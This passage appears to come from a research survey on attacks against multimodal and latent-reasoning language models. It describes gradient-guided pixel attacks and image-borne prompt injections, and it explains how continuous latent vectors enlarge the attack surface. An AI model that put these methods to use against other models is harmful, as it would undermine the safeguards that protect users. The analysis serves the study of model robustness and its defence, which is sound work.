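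Chen and colleagues point out, though, that attacks are far easier to find among continuous pixels than among discrete tokens. An attacker with access to the weights can follow gradients through the encoder back to the pixels and only has to round each colour value at the end. Without the weights, he has to rely on trial and error or on images built for another model.

None of the studies discussed so far reports the norms of image vectors or their distances from the nearest tokens. Those measurements would be useful, but they need a different interpretation. A long image vector isn't necessarily unusual for the model, since many designs normalize away its length before the first attention step. A multimodal model is also trained on many image vectors, so a vector can be far from every token and still resemble the training data. To find out whether an adversarial image gives the model unusual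 inputs, one should compare its vectors with those of ordinary images as well as with tokens.

Safety training on text may still help with images. Chen and colleagues found their model secure against adaptive injections through images, although they had not trained it to resist them. But an image can carry an injection as readable text or as tiny changes to its pixels, and resistance to one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

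In latent reasoning, the model itself can produce input vectors that aren't in the embedding table. Instead of choosing a token at each step, some methods feed back a continuous vector, such as the final hidden state or a probability-weighted average of token embeddings. The average stays inside the convex hull of the token embeddings, but the hidden state can lie outside it.

Someone who types a prompt into such a model causes off-vocabulary vectors to enter it, but can't set them directly. Apart from any randomness in the method, each prompt determines its vectors, so text still reaches only countably many of them. A vector chosen at random would almost surely not be among them, as with the steered activations that Mishra and colleagues studied. But the reachable vectors are no longer limited to a few hundred thousand rows that a defender can list and test. They depend on the whole prompt,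 and a longer prompt gives an attacker more of them to choose from.
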